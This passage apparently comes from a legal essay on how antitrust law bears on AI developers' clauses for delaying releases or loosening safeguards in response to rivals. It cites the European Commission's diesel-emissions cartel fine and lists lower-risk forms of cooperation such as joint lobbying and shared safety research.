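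Competitor clauses are probably lawful under antitrust law because each company writes its own without needing anyone else's agreement. A company may decide on its own to delay, even after seeing a rival delay. But the antitrust risk grows as the clauses become better at preventing a race. A company could promise to hold back for as long as every rival has made the same promise and is keeping it. Such a promise would be well suited to a prisoner's dilemma, but it also resembles an offer that rivals accept by publishing the same words. The Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies merely for inviting competitors to collude.

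Competition law can also deter AI developers from lowering their safeguards to match a rival's. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers that agreed on a low standard of safeguards would run a similar risk. A loosening clause that one company writes and applies by itself involves no such agreement.

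Developers can cooperate in ways that carry less antitrust risk than agreeing to delay a release. They can lobby together for a law, and American courts protect such lobbying even when the law would restrict competition. They can probably share safety research and develop common tests, provided each company decides for itself what to do with the results, but exchanging planned release dates would be riskier. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular arrangement, or ask Congress for an exemption. A delay required by law would avoid the problem, because the companies would not be agreeing to it among themselves.
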